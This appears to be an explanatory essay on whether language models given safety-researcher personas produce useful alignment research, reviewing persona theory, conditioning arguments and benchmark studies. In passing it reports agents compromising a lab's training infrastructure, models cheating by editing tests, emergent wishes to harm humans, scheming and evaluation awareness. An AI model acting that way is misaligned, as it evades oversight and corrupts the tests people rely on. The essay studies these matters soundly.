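# Can language models playing the role of safety researchers produce useful research, or only an imitation of it?

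## What personas are and what would count as useful safety research

A large language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a document or conversation and produces a likely continuation. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic turn these models into assistants, and users often ask the assistants to answer in a role. A persona is a role, identity or character that a model is told to adopt when it answers. An expert persona presents the model as an expert in the subject of the task ("You are a leading AI safety researcher"). In a critic persona, the model is told to attack, doubt or review a piece of work.

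AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which Fortune (2026) describes as ensuring that models follow human intentions and adhere to human values. AI companies hope to hand part of this research to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how far the company has automated its own work, gives help with alignment as one reason to build an automated researcher. OpenAI also concedes that it does not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops AI. According to Fortune, many safety experts fear that process because alignment may not keep pace with other capabilities.

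Anyone can try a small version of the same thing by telling a chat model to be a safety researcher and asking it for ideas. The answer will usually sound right, but it may not be research, and the role may not have affected its quality. A model might produce good safety ideas without a role, or a role might improve its ideas but still leave them poor.

### How a model gets its persona

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict how documents continue by training on a large body of books, news articles, code and forum threads. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that to continue a worked answer to "What is 347 × 28?" well, the model needs some method of multiplication, and to continue a speech by Barack Obama well, it needs some model of Obama. In post-training, developers give the model dialogues between a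 user and a character called the Assistant, and adjust its weights (the numbers that pretraining set) so that helpful and accurate replies become more likely. On this account, the Assistant is a persona that post-training refines from what the model learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues find this account useful but are unsure how complete it is.

A persona prompt is added after both stages and doesn't change the model's weights. The model uses those weights to assign a probability to every possible next word, given the text so far. Adding "You are an AI safety expert" to that text changes which continuations are probable, so the model may take up the vocabulary, the concerns and perhaps the working habits of the people its training text describes that way. But whatever the model knows about alignment was already in its weights, or comes from the rest of the prompt and any tools it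 can use.

Developers can put the role in the system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's current guide to its Claude models, gives a one-sentence example that makes the model a coding assistant specializing in Python. The question then follows in the user's message. Users can also write the role in their own message. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) gives "Take the role of an elementary-school tutor" as a typical instruction. The model conditions its answer on the role text in both cases, but the placement can matter. Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than their predecessors did.

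Anthropic now claims less for giving Claude a role than it did in 2025. Its documentation that year told developers that a role could "dramatically improve" Claude's performance, and listed better accuracy in legal analysis and financial modeling among the benefits. The current guide mentions only a focus on "behavior and tone". This revision isn't experimental evidence about whether roles improve performance, and the models also changed between the two versions.

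Someone who wants answers in the manner of a particular researcher can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on that person's essays, posts and talks. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the effect can persist when the prompt never mentions the person. Training on text *about* a character can work too. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When the prompt told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training had contained no demonstration of this. Pasting the researcher's essays into the prompt may produce similar answers, but it only adds to the model's input and leaves the weights unchanged.

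### What safety researchers work on

Some questions in the field call for an experiment, such as whether training a model in one narrow bad habit makes it worse in general. Betley and colleagues, whose work Marks and colleagues review, trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. After this training, the models also expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world. When the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, this broader change did not appear. Another team can repeat the experiment to check the results.

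Conceptual questions concern what a term should cover or what a piece of evidence could establish. For example, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses "scheming" for any AI agent that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. (An agent here is a model that can take actions, such as running code, over many steps.) Other authors reserve the word for models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. A model could pass a test built for the narrower sense and still scheme in the wider one. Experiments alone can't settle which sense a safety test should use, so researchers have to argue for one based on the test's purpose.

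Another area is containment, which means limiting what a powerful system can reach or affect. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to train models in containers, which are closed-off environments for running programs. It restored the service with significant additional restrictions, and training of the affected kind dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. In a case like this, containment researchers would need to work out which connections and permissions an agent needs during training, and how to cut off the rest without halting research.

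### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Research tasks also differ in how easily people can judge whether they succeeded. In November 2024, Jan Leike distinguished "crisp" from "fuzzy" tasks on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, and Bowkis and colleagues build on that distinction. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, has clear criteria that let people verify success. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a paper implies for the field, lacks clear criteria, and competent experts may disagree about the result.

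A fuzzy task can still be easy. People can reliably tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule they use. Bowkis and colleagues call a task hard to supervise when it is fuzzy and human judgment of the output is also systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium of light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to drop it. The counterpart in alignment is estimating, from many indirect tests, how likely the next model is to be scheming.

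Alignment has many such tasks because researchers cannot measure what they care about. A team that wants a more capable model can train one, check its score on a benchmark and try again, but nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm to see what happens. Researchers therefore use proxies, such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity, or trials on weaker and safer models, and must judge how much they can infer from the proxy about the real case.

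Researchers disagree about how much of the field this affects. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, argues that several areas already have usable measures. For example, one AI can audit another for bad behavior, and automated attacks can test the methods that keep a model under control. Leike, who works at Anthropic, grants that research taste (skill at choosing which questions, proposals and experiments are worth pursuing) is fuzzy, but says such decisions take up only a very small fraction of his team's time on alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that tasks that look clear-cut involve many small judgment calls. Whoever automates an attack on a model must still choose which behaviors to look for, how to build the test environment and how to read an ambiguous transcript. Decisions that take little time can strongly affect the conclusion, so Leike's estimate,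 even if it is right, does not settle the disagreement.

### The standard for useful work

Here, an output counts as useful safety research if it is new, sound and worth acting on. An idea is new to the degree that it is absent from earlier work. Only a search can establish this, because an idea may seem new to readers just because they haven't read the earlier work. An idea is sound if its reasoning, assumptions and proposed test hold up. It is worth acting on if a competent team would have reason to assign people or computing time to it because the answer would change something the team does. By the same standard, a useful objection is correct, has not already been addressed, and would change the work. Pastiche is text that has the vocabulary and form of the field's research but makes no new, sound contribution.

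Two invented proposals show the difference. Both are about whether a model behaves better when it has reason to believe someone is testing it.

> We would take 100 coding tasks on which the model sometimes cheats by editing the tests, and make two copies of each. The copies would differ only in the name of one file, which would be "safety_eval" in one and "billing_utils" in the other. We would run the model 40 times on each copy. We predict that it will cheat at least five percentage points less often on the "safety_eval" copies. A gap of less than one point would count against the idea.

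> We propose a unified framework that integrates interpretability probes with scalable oversight to detect evaluation awareness dynamically. By combining complementary signals across diverse threat models, the framework will support robust alignment assurances under distribution shift.

All the technical terms in the framework proposal are real, such as interpretability probes (tools that read a model's internal activity) and scalable oversight (supervising work that people cannot easily check). But the proposal doesn't specify a model, a measurement or a result that would show it to be wrong, so a team that wanted to carry it out would first have to design the research.

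The main merit of the file-name proposal is that the experiment could prove its prediction wrong. With 4,000 runs of each version and a cheating rate of about a fifth, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 percentage points, so a real gap of five points would be easy to detect. A reviewer could still object that one file name may be too faint a hint. In that case, a null result would be evidence against an effect of this particular hint, but we could conclude little from it about tests in general.

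The file-name proposal is specific enough to check, and its novelty is also doubtful. Leike reports that Anthropic has already estimated how far awareness of testing affects its models' behavior, and that for one, Claude Opus 4.5, it found and removed a dataset that caused much of this awareness. The proposal would need to show what its experiment adds. If it did add something, the result would be useful, because a laboratory could use it to judge how far to trust its own safety tests.

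### Persona against baseline, AI against people

Discussions of AI "acting as a safety researcher" often confuse two comparisons. One is between a model with a persona and the no-persona baseline, which is the same model doing the same task without an assigned role. The other is between AI and human researchers. Suppose reviewers judge twenty proposals from each source without knowing where they came from, and find six useful ones from the model with an expert persona, six from the same model without it, and four from human researchers. The AI would have done well, but the persona would have contributed nothing. If the counts were three, one and nine, the persona might have helped a little, but the AI would still be far behind the human researchers.

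*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) puts the first comparison into a formula. If M(p, T) is a model's score on task T with persona p, and ∅ is the empty persona, then the advantage of an expert persona is M(p, T) − M(∅, T). The paper also reviews 21 earlier papers that used personas to improve performance. Several had no empty-persona control, one used a stronger model to process the persona's answers, and fifteen tested only OpenAI's models.

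The effect of a role is also harder to isolate when the prompt includes a research direction, meaning a starting topic or approach. For example, "You are an interpretability researcher; find a way to detect lying from a model's internal activity" assigns both. If the ideas improve, the direction may be the cause. A fair test would include the direction in both versions of the prompt and the role in only one.

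The baseline model already has a character, which it acquired in post-training. Researchers at Anthropic looked at how three models represent different personas internally and found that the representations differ mainly in how much the persona resembles the ordinary Assistant. Evaluators, consultants and analysts are close to the Assistant, while ghosts and hermits are far from it. A safety researcher presumably belongs with the analysts, so telling the model to be one may not change it much.

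*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) scores models on how often they agree with experienced researchers about which of two safety proposals is better. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. That increase is evidence about the model, but it doesn't show whether giving Claude a persona would have made a difference.

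The models in these comparisons are already capable research workers. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026.

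Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's employees move from executing tasks that someone else has specified, to designing their own approach to a goal, to deciding which problems are worth working on. The agents' work at OpenAI still tends toward the early stages. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

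## Arguments about whether imitating researchers can yield new research

If a language model could predict a good safety researcher's next paper in full, the work would be available before the researcher had done it. *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, quotes a short forum post that had already raised this possibility in 2019. The post was about GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and argued that once a successor could converse as well as a person, developers could run a network of simulated safety researchers. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* claims that the training data already contain the ingredients of an alignment researcher, and that users only have to extract them.

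The capability was a premise of these arguments. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, for example, starts from a hypothetical model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 and assumes it could fill in for the top alignment researchers of the day.

### The case for simulating researchers

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth, presents the case for simulating researchers before arguing against it. The case is that simulated researchers would probably do at least as well as the real ones and could work faster than real time. Imitation is also a simple goal to train for, and faithful copies of researchers would have aims about as good as the originals'. Wentworth assumes that training produces an imitator rather than a system that behaves like one while pursuing a different goal.

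A proposal on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, was to collect everything a researcher has written, fine-tune the best available model on it, and repeat whenever a better model comes out. This was meant as an easier substitute for the ideal of uploading researchers' minds to computers and running thousands of copies. The proposer wanted a small version of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment group, that could look for ways around a set of containment measures or explain how a proposed solution to alignment might fail. The first version was only a prompt, which told the model to be the world's top alignment expert and to think it very likely that self-improving AI would emerge before 2030. Because a prompt like that supplies some conclusions along with the role, the model's agreement with them is no evidence that they are true.

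A reader of the proposal suggested asking the researcher and the replica the same questions, then having the researcher rate the replica as a substitute. But this test measures resemblance, so a replica that restated the researcher's published positions could score very well without adding anything, and one that had a good new idea might be rated lower for it.

### Wentworth's objections

Wentworth distinguishes simulating a researcher from predicting a researcher's text. A simulated researcher, such as an uploaded mind, would keep thinking in a stable environment for as long as the work took. A language model given the heading of a "johnswentworth post from the year 2050" predicts what such a document would contain. The real post would depend on decades of failed experiments, conversations and discarded drafts, and the model would have to predict where they led. This objection is sound for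 a model that only writes, but it has less force for current agents, which can do some of that work themselves by running experiments, reading the results and changing their plans.

Another objection is that a model may generalize too little or too well from its training text. If it generalizes too little, the 2050 post will repeat what Wentworth has already written. If it generalizes too well, and AI is likely to take over before 2050, the model may predict that a superhuman AI wrote the post, posing as Wentworth to manipulate the reader. Useful prompts have to avoid both failures, and Wentworth doesn't know how much room that leaves, or whether it is enough.

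Early evidence pointed to the risk of repetition. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, found that GPT-3.5 tended to write from the standpoint of the present even when they told it to write from the future. An earlier model in the series often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, although it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. The pattern was erratic, and the model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it when dated 2100. People who ask a model for research ideas today seldom ask for a document from 2050, so the takeover scenario has little bearing on ordinary use. The risk of repetition remains, because a useful idea must go beyond the existing text.

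Wentworth argues that a prompt can't put the model in a calm world where researchers had fifty years to work. The model treats the prompt as an observation and continues it according to the most likely explanation in the world it has learned about. A person who sees a wet street can infer that it rained, but not if they wet the street themselves with a hose. Prompting is like seeing the wet street, whereas creating the calm world would require an intervention, like using the hose. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a document called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which might be a textbook but could also be an April Fools' post. They suggest adding more observations, such as reviews from reliable sources, or training the model on text labelled with its date and web address, so that a prompt can specify both.

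This objection is weaker for chat models, because post-training teaches them to treat a prompt as a request. If the user asks for an analysis that assumes AI progress has stopped, the model will usually write one. But making that assumption doesn't give the model knowledge of what fifty years of research would have discovered.

Wentworth's broadest objection is that imitating researchers can help only if we are already fairly close to solving alignment. Selecting an outcome with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits of what he calls optimization pressure. If a model puts humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI at 1 in 32, getting to a world in which the researchers succeed takes 5 bits. If the chance is about one in a million, it takes 20 bits, and in most of the worlds where humanity survives, it does so because an asteroid or a nuclear war stopped AI first, not because alignment researchers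 finished their work.

A commenter replied that a model can easily continue a text set in an unlikely world. If each day is equally likely to be rainy or dry, any particular sequence of rainy and dry days over a 30-day month has a probability of one in 2³⁰, which is 30 bits, yet a model can easily continue a story set in that month. The improbability of a world is separate from the difficulty of the work done in it, and Wentworth's argument conflates the two. The argument also applies mainly to requests for a complete solution. If a competent researcher would probably notice a missing control condition within a week, then noticing it is a likely continuation of that researcher's work, and asking for it takes very few bits. The objection therefore gives little reason to doubt that models can make ordinary contributions, and more reason to doubt that they can make breakthroughs.

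Wentworth called the idea the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas". He said anyone who suddenly had a human-level model and no time should try it, starting with the near future and reading the outputs before going further.

### Which author a prompt selects

*Simulators* distinguishes the model, or "simulator," from the characters in the text it produces, or "simulacra." A single predictor can write characters with opposite goals, just as the same laws of physics govern kind and cruel people. The essay's "prediction orthogonality thesis" holds that a predictor can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill up to a limit set by the model's own power. A better predictor can therefore simulate better researchers, but it can also simulate mediocre ones more accurately.

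Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a language model's role-play to a game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object before answering questions, but a model picks nothing and just gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, a model playing a safety researcher doesn't settle on a particular researcher. Many characters fit the text so far, and each new sentence rules some out.

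The output can be written as a sum over possible authors:

P(y | x) = Σₐ P(a | x) · P(y | a, x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a continuation and a is a possible author. P(y | a, x) is the probability that this author would continue the prompt with y. P(a | x) is the author's weight, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to P(a) · P(x | a). An author therefore gets more weight if such authors are common in the training text and if they would be likely to write the prompt. The formula describes the model's output and doesn't require the network to contain a list of authors.

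This explains how a flattering role can backfire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outstanding researchers wrote 1% of the documents about AI safety. The phrase "a brilliant AI safety researcher" appears in one in 10,000 of their documents, because they rarely describe themselves that way, but in one in 1,000 of everyone else's, which include magazine profiles, press releases and fiction. After the model reads the phrase, the weight it assigns to outstanding researchers falls from 1% to about 0.1%. Most of the weight is now on people who write about brilliance, so the most likely continuation is a typical portrayal of it. An opening such as an exact account of a failed experiment might be twenty times as common among outstanding researchers as among the rest, which would raise their weight from 1% to about 17%.

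Hubinger and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. They gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there was unfortunately no single solution, which is a fair prediction of what a paper with that title would contain. They then put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, after the Alignment Research Center, a respected research group. This time GPT-3.5 wrote that the report presented a full solution and would offer "a set of principles and strategies" for designing AI. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as at least seemingly a real attempt, but admit that they couldn't tell whether it was the model's best one. By the standard set out earlier it is pastiche, because it is more confident than the first text but contains no method that anyone could test.

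Hubinger and colleagues proposed choosing the conditions more carefully, so that the model would predict human researchers doing excellent work in a world without dangerous AI. This becomes harder as the requested work gets better. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game was almost certainly played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong one had to come from a computer. Similarly, if a prompt implies superhuman alignment research, the more likely author is an AI, perhaps one with bad intentions. Hubinger and colleagues estimated that conditioning is safe only up to roughly what the best conceivable group of humans could produce. They advised asking for gradually better work and stopping when the answers no longer improve.

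This work dates from a time when researchers could treat a chat model as a predictor with a little extra training. Shanahan and colleagues limited their discussion to models that had not undergone reinforcement learning. Some of this work has held up well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger reports that predictive training has continued to produce predictors even as models have grown substantially, and that misaligned personas have been the main practical problem of this type so far.

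Marks and colleagues restated the theory in 2026. In their version, pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas, and each later training example raises the weight of the personas that would have given the reply it contains. In one experiment they review, a model trained to use archaic bird names also began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states. The bird names had acted as evidence about which persona was speaking. Marks and colleagues add that post-training scaled up a great deal during 2025, but the theory did not become noticeably worse at predicting how assistants behave.

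If they are right, a role in the prompt influences an assistant less than we would expect from the invented numbers, because post-training has already supplied much evidence about who is speaking. Both a caricature of brilliance and a large improvement are then less likely, though controlled tests are needed to measure the effect. A role also wouldn't correct the model's own errors. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author whose character says that water boils at 50°C because the author believes it. The author would make the same mistake if the character were a physicist.

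### How a model can outperform the people it imitates

So far the argument suggests that an imitator can at best match the people it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, show when that is true and when it isn't. In their idealized setting, k experts label the data and the model learns the average of their answer distributions:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

If the model samples its answers from the average of the experts' answer distributions, its expected score is the average of their scores, so it can't beat the best expert. The result changes with the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favors the most probable answers. At a temperature near zero, the model nearly always gives the most probable answer, which amounts to a vote among the experts.

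Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small models only on human chess games. One model was trained on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature near zero, the first two played at around 1500, above everyone in their training data. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a key moment, but they blunder in different ways, so the good move is still the most common choice. The improvement came mostly from a small share of positions.

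The third model did not surpass the players whose games it was trained on, and those games were less varied. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes them. Better players may know things that averaging over weaker players cannot recover.

How often a majority of experts is right depends on how their errors are related. Suppose three experts answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability p. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

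| Three experts | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Each right 80% of the time, independent errors | 89.6% |
| Each right 80% of the time, identical errors | 80% |
| Each right 40% of the time, independent errors | 35.2% |

If experts make their mistakes independently, adding voters widens the gap between strong and weak groups. With 25 experts, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time when each expert is right 80% of the time, but only about 15% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. When there are many possible answers, as in chess, the right one can win with only 40% of the votes, provided the other votes are split among different wrong answers.

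Which case fits a young field like AI safety depends on the question. Many trained people can usually tell whether an experiment has a bug or a missing control, and they overlook different things, so a model that has absorbed their habits could be more reliable than any of them. By contrast, few people have studied whether a particular test would catch a scheming model, and those who have tend to read the same essays and share the same assumptions, so they probably make similar errors. A majority vote of nineteenth-century physicists would have wrongly endorsed the luminiferous aether. On such questions, I expect a model's most probable answer to be the field's current opinion, whether or not it is correct.

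Imitation looks more promising when experts specialize. Zhang and colleagues also prove that if each expert is right within one area and guesses at random elsewhere, a low-temperature model can be right in all the areas and so beat every expert overall. Safety research has specialists who rarely read each other's work, and a model that has read all of them might notice that one group's method solves another's problem. The model would still be drawing on answers that somebody already had, and Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors this way is no evidence that a model can find novel solutions beyond human experts.

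Giving a model a persona could improve or worsen its research. A role such as "interpretability researcher" might lead the model to give more weight to people who know the subject. But if part of the model's strength comes from pooling many people's judgment, telling it to answer as one named researcher may lose some of that strength and reintroduce that person's particular mistakes.

### Learning from results

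The theories above all assume a model that learns from text. Developers now also train models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training makes successful attempts more likely. This training rewards the model for writing a program that passes its tests or a proof that can be verified, rather than for matching what a human would have written.

In chess, networks trained without human games have become much stronger than those trained to imitate players. Zhang and colleagues' imitators reached a rating of about 1500. Marks and colleagues point to the networks that Silver and colleagues trained in 2017, which had no persona to draw on. Those networks started with random weights and no human games, and reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go.

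Language models start from pretraining, so it is less clear how much reinforcement learning adds to them. Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point. With such a penalty, the ideal result gives each answer a probability

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the answer's probability before this training, r(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a correct method appears in one attempt in 1,000, success earns a reward of 1, failure earns 0, and β is 0.1. The factor for success is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the share of correct attempts rises to about 96%. Imitation would have left it at 0.1%. But an answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. Hubinger and colleagues accordingly treat this kind of training as another way of conditioning a predictor.

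In practice the limit is looser than the formula implies. A long solution has many steps, and fairly ordinary steps can combine into something no person has written. Training on easier problems can also make a model more likely to produce the steps needed for harder ones. The experiments that Marks and colleagues review have mixed results. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in their pretraining data, which suggests that later training mostly brings out existing abilities. But Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the ability from scratch.

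A language model can do more than repeat what researchers usually say. If it has a small chance of producing an idea, and a test can recognize that idea, training can make the model produce it often. AI agents have found working methods for some measurable safety problems. Those results came from the test and the search, and they are not evidence that playing the role of a researcher helps.

The argument depends on how good the test is. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues for starting with the parts of alignment research that experiments or formal methods can check, and using the results to help automate the conceptual parts. For conceptual work the reward usually has to come from people's judgment, which brings back the problem of imitation, because the model learns to write what its graders approve of. *Training AI to do alignment research* warns that a model trained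 on research its trainers can't do will repeat the trainers' "bad takes". In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth likewise expects the main bottleneck to be the ignorance of the person commissioning the work.

The usual reply is that people successfully delegate work they couldn't do themselves, because checking a result is often much easier than producing it. That is true of tasks with clear criteria for success, but much less true of disputes like the one between the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano over how suddenly AI would become powerful. In 2021, many people in the field had read both sides and still couldn't tell who was right. A third position from a model, argued as well as the other two, wouldn't have helped them decide.

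## Controlled tests of expert personas

Researchers test an expert persona by giving a model the same questions with and without the role and comparing the scores. Most use questions with known answers, such as algebra problems and multiple-choice exams, because these are easy to mark. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) gives the usual reason for expecting a role to raise scores, which is that the role supplies context for the task and so activates more relevant knowledge in the model.

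### Early results that seemed to conflict

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, found large gains in accuracy from giving GPT-3.5 a role. They set up each role in a short exchange before the question. For math problems, the user told the model that it was an excellent math teacher, and the model replied in that role. They sampled several such replies, kept the one that best fitted the role, and put the whole exchange before every problem. Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra word problems, and from 23.8% to 84.2% on a task that involves joining the last letters of several words.

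An example from the letters task suggests why the gain was so large. Given the words "Williams Reza Ashton Lillian" and no role, GPT-3.5 immediately gave the wrong answer, "saznln". When playing a teacher, it went through the words one at a time and reached the correct answer, "sann". On three of the twelve benchmarks, GPT-3.5 did not reason in steps unless the prompt led it to, and those three had the largest gains. On two of them, the standard instruction "Let's think step by step" worked better than the role.

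Kong and colleagues describe the role as an implicit trigger for step-by-step reasoning. This can't be the whole explanation, because on AQuA the model already wrote out its steps, and the standard instruction to think step by step raised its accuracy only to 53.9%. But a model that reasons step by step by default benefits less from such a trigger.

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024) found that none of 162 roles, from mother to software engineer, made language models answer questions significantly better than they did with no role. They gave nine open models (models whose weights anyone can download) 2,410 questions from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions, both alone and with a line such as "You are a lawyer". Some roles made the answers worse, and for two of the models no role made a significant difference. Roles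 from the question's own field did slightly better than other roles.

Accuracy rose significantly when Zheng and colleagues picked the best role for each question after seeing the answers. But when they tried to predict the best role in advance, their methods often did no better than choosing at random. Picking afterwards would raise accuracy even if roles only changed the answers at random. Suppose that any change of wording gives a model an independent 5% chance of correctly answering a question it otherwise gets wrong. With 162 roles, the chance that at least one produces the right answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁶², or more than 99.9%.

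The two results conflict less than they appear to, because MMLU mostly tests what a model knows, while the letters task tests whether it works through the steps. A role that prompts a model to work carefully would help with the letters task but couldn't supply a fact the model doesn't know.

In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". Results varied more among the personas than among the paraphrases in all seven models and on all five datasets. Some of this variation was for the worse, so it doesn't support using a role to raise accuracy.

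### Three measures of what a persona does

Luz de Araujo and colleagues set three requirements for personas and defined a measure for each. Expertise in the subject should not lower a model's score, irrelevant details should not change it, and the more relevant the expertise, the more it should raise the score.

Expertise advantage, Adv(p, T), is the gap defined earlier between the scores with and without the persona, M(p, T) − M(∅, T). It should be zero or more. Luz de Araujo and colleagues don't require it to be positive, because a good model should be competent without being told to be an expert.

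Robustness is the worst result among a set I of personas that have nothing to do with the task, such as a name or a favorite color:

Rob(I, T) = min Adv(p, T), over all p in I

Suppose a model scores 70% on a math test without a persona, 71% as Gustavo, 69% as Yumi and 64% as Victor. Its robustness is −6 points, and the ideal is zero.

Fidelity compares two rankings of the same personas, one by the level of relevant expertise they claim and the other by their scores:

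Fid(P) = τ(expected ranking, observed ranking)

Here τ is Kendall's rank correlation between the expected ranking of the personas and their ranking by score. If C pairs of personas are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, then τ = (C − D)/(C + D). Suppose we expect an expert in elastic collisions to do better on a physics question than an expert in mechanics, who should do better than an expert in physics. If the mechanics expert scores highest and the physics expert lowest, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ is 1/3. A value of 1 means that the scores are in exactly the order the claimed expertise predicts, and −1 means that they are in the reverse order.

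Luz de Araujo and colleagues applied these measures to nine open models on 27 tasks, with 21,575 questions on factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Some expert personas stayed the same for a whole task ("You are an expert in biology"). Another model wrote the others to fit each question, at broad, focused and niche levels of specialization.

Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the role improved the score or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. That range counts every null result as a success, which makes personas look more helpful than they were. Llama-3.1-70B did especially well, with no significant losses from experts written for each question, but its focused experts significantly improved the score in only 37% of tasks. With Gemma-2-27B, niche experts lowered the score in 22% of tasks, twice as many as they improved. Expert personas did not help with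 physics or engineering in any of the models.

Irrelevant details had a significant effect in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the detail, and the largest drops were almost 30 points. Since the measure takes the worst of twelve names or six colors, chance alone would usually make it slightly negative. But Luz de Araujo and colleagues also fitted a regression predicting the gap from the baseline by persona type, and irrelevant personas again lowered performance significantly. A prompt that names its alignment researcher "Dr. Elena Marsh" therefore adds an irrelevant detail that could affect the answers.

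The results for fidelity were weak. For most models and tasks, expert personas from the right field, a related field and an unrelated field performed about equally well. Across all the data, each step toward the right field added 0.2 percentage points to accuracy, and each step toward a narrower specialty added 0.8. These differences were statistically significant but too small for a user to notice.

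Even the gains from narrow experts may not come from the role, because the persona can also contain a hint. "You are an expert in elastic collisions" identifies the part of physics the question is about. In one task, the model is supposed to follow a passage that contradicts well-known facts. One of the sample experts for tasks like this knows how to apply information from a text "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is practically an instruction for solving the task. To isolate the effect of the role, the baseline prompt would need the same hint, as it would with an assigned research direction.

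Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried to reduce the damage by telling models to ignore irrelevant attributes, or by having them answer without a persona first and then revise in character. These methods made the two largest models tested, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, more robust, but lowered the performance of the smaller ones.

### How an expert role can lower accuracy

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested personas of different lengths in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. The shortest was a label such as "You are a mathematician", and the longest was a paragraph of about 150 tokens (words or parts of words) on the expert's knowledge and habits. Accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest and 66.3% with the longest.

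Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode, which interferes with recalling facts. This would also explain why personas helped with tasks that depend on following instructions. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions that an LLM judge scores from 1 to 10, expert personas raised the score for extracting information by 0.65 and for science and engineering questions by 0.60, but lowered the score for coding by 0.65. Each category has only ten questions, and the reported margins are often around half a point, so the results for single categories are uncertain.

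On one benchmark, a persona called Safety Monitor raised the model's refusal rate for manipulative requests from 53.2% to 70.9%. The persona's instructions are to watch for harmful content, so more refusals were to be expected. Refusing harmful requests is a different skill from safety research, so the result is not evidence that a model does better research as a safety expert.

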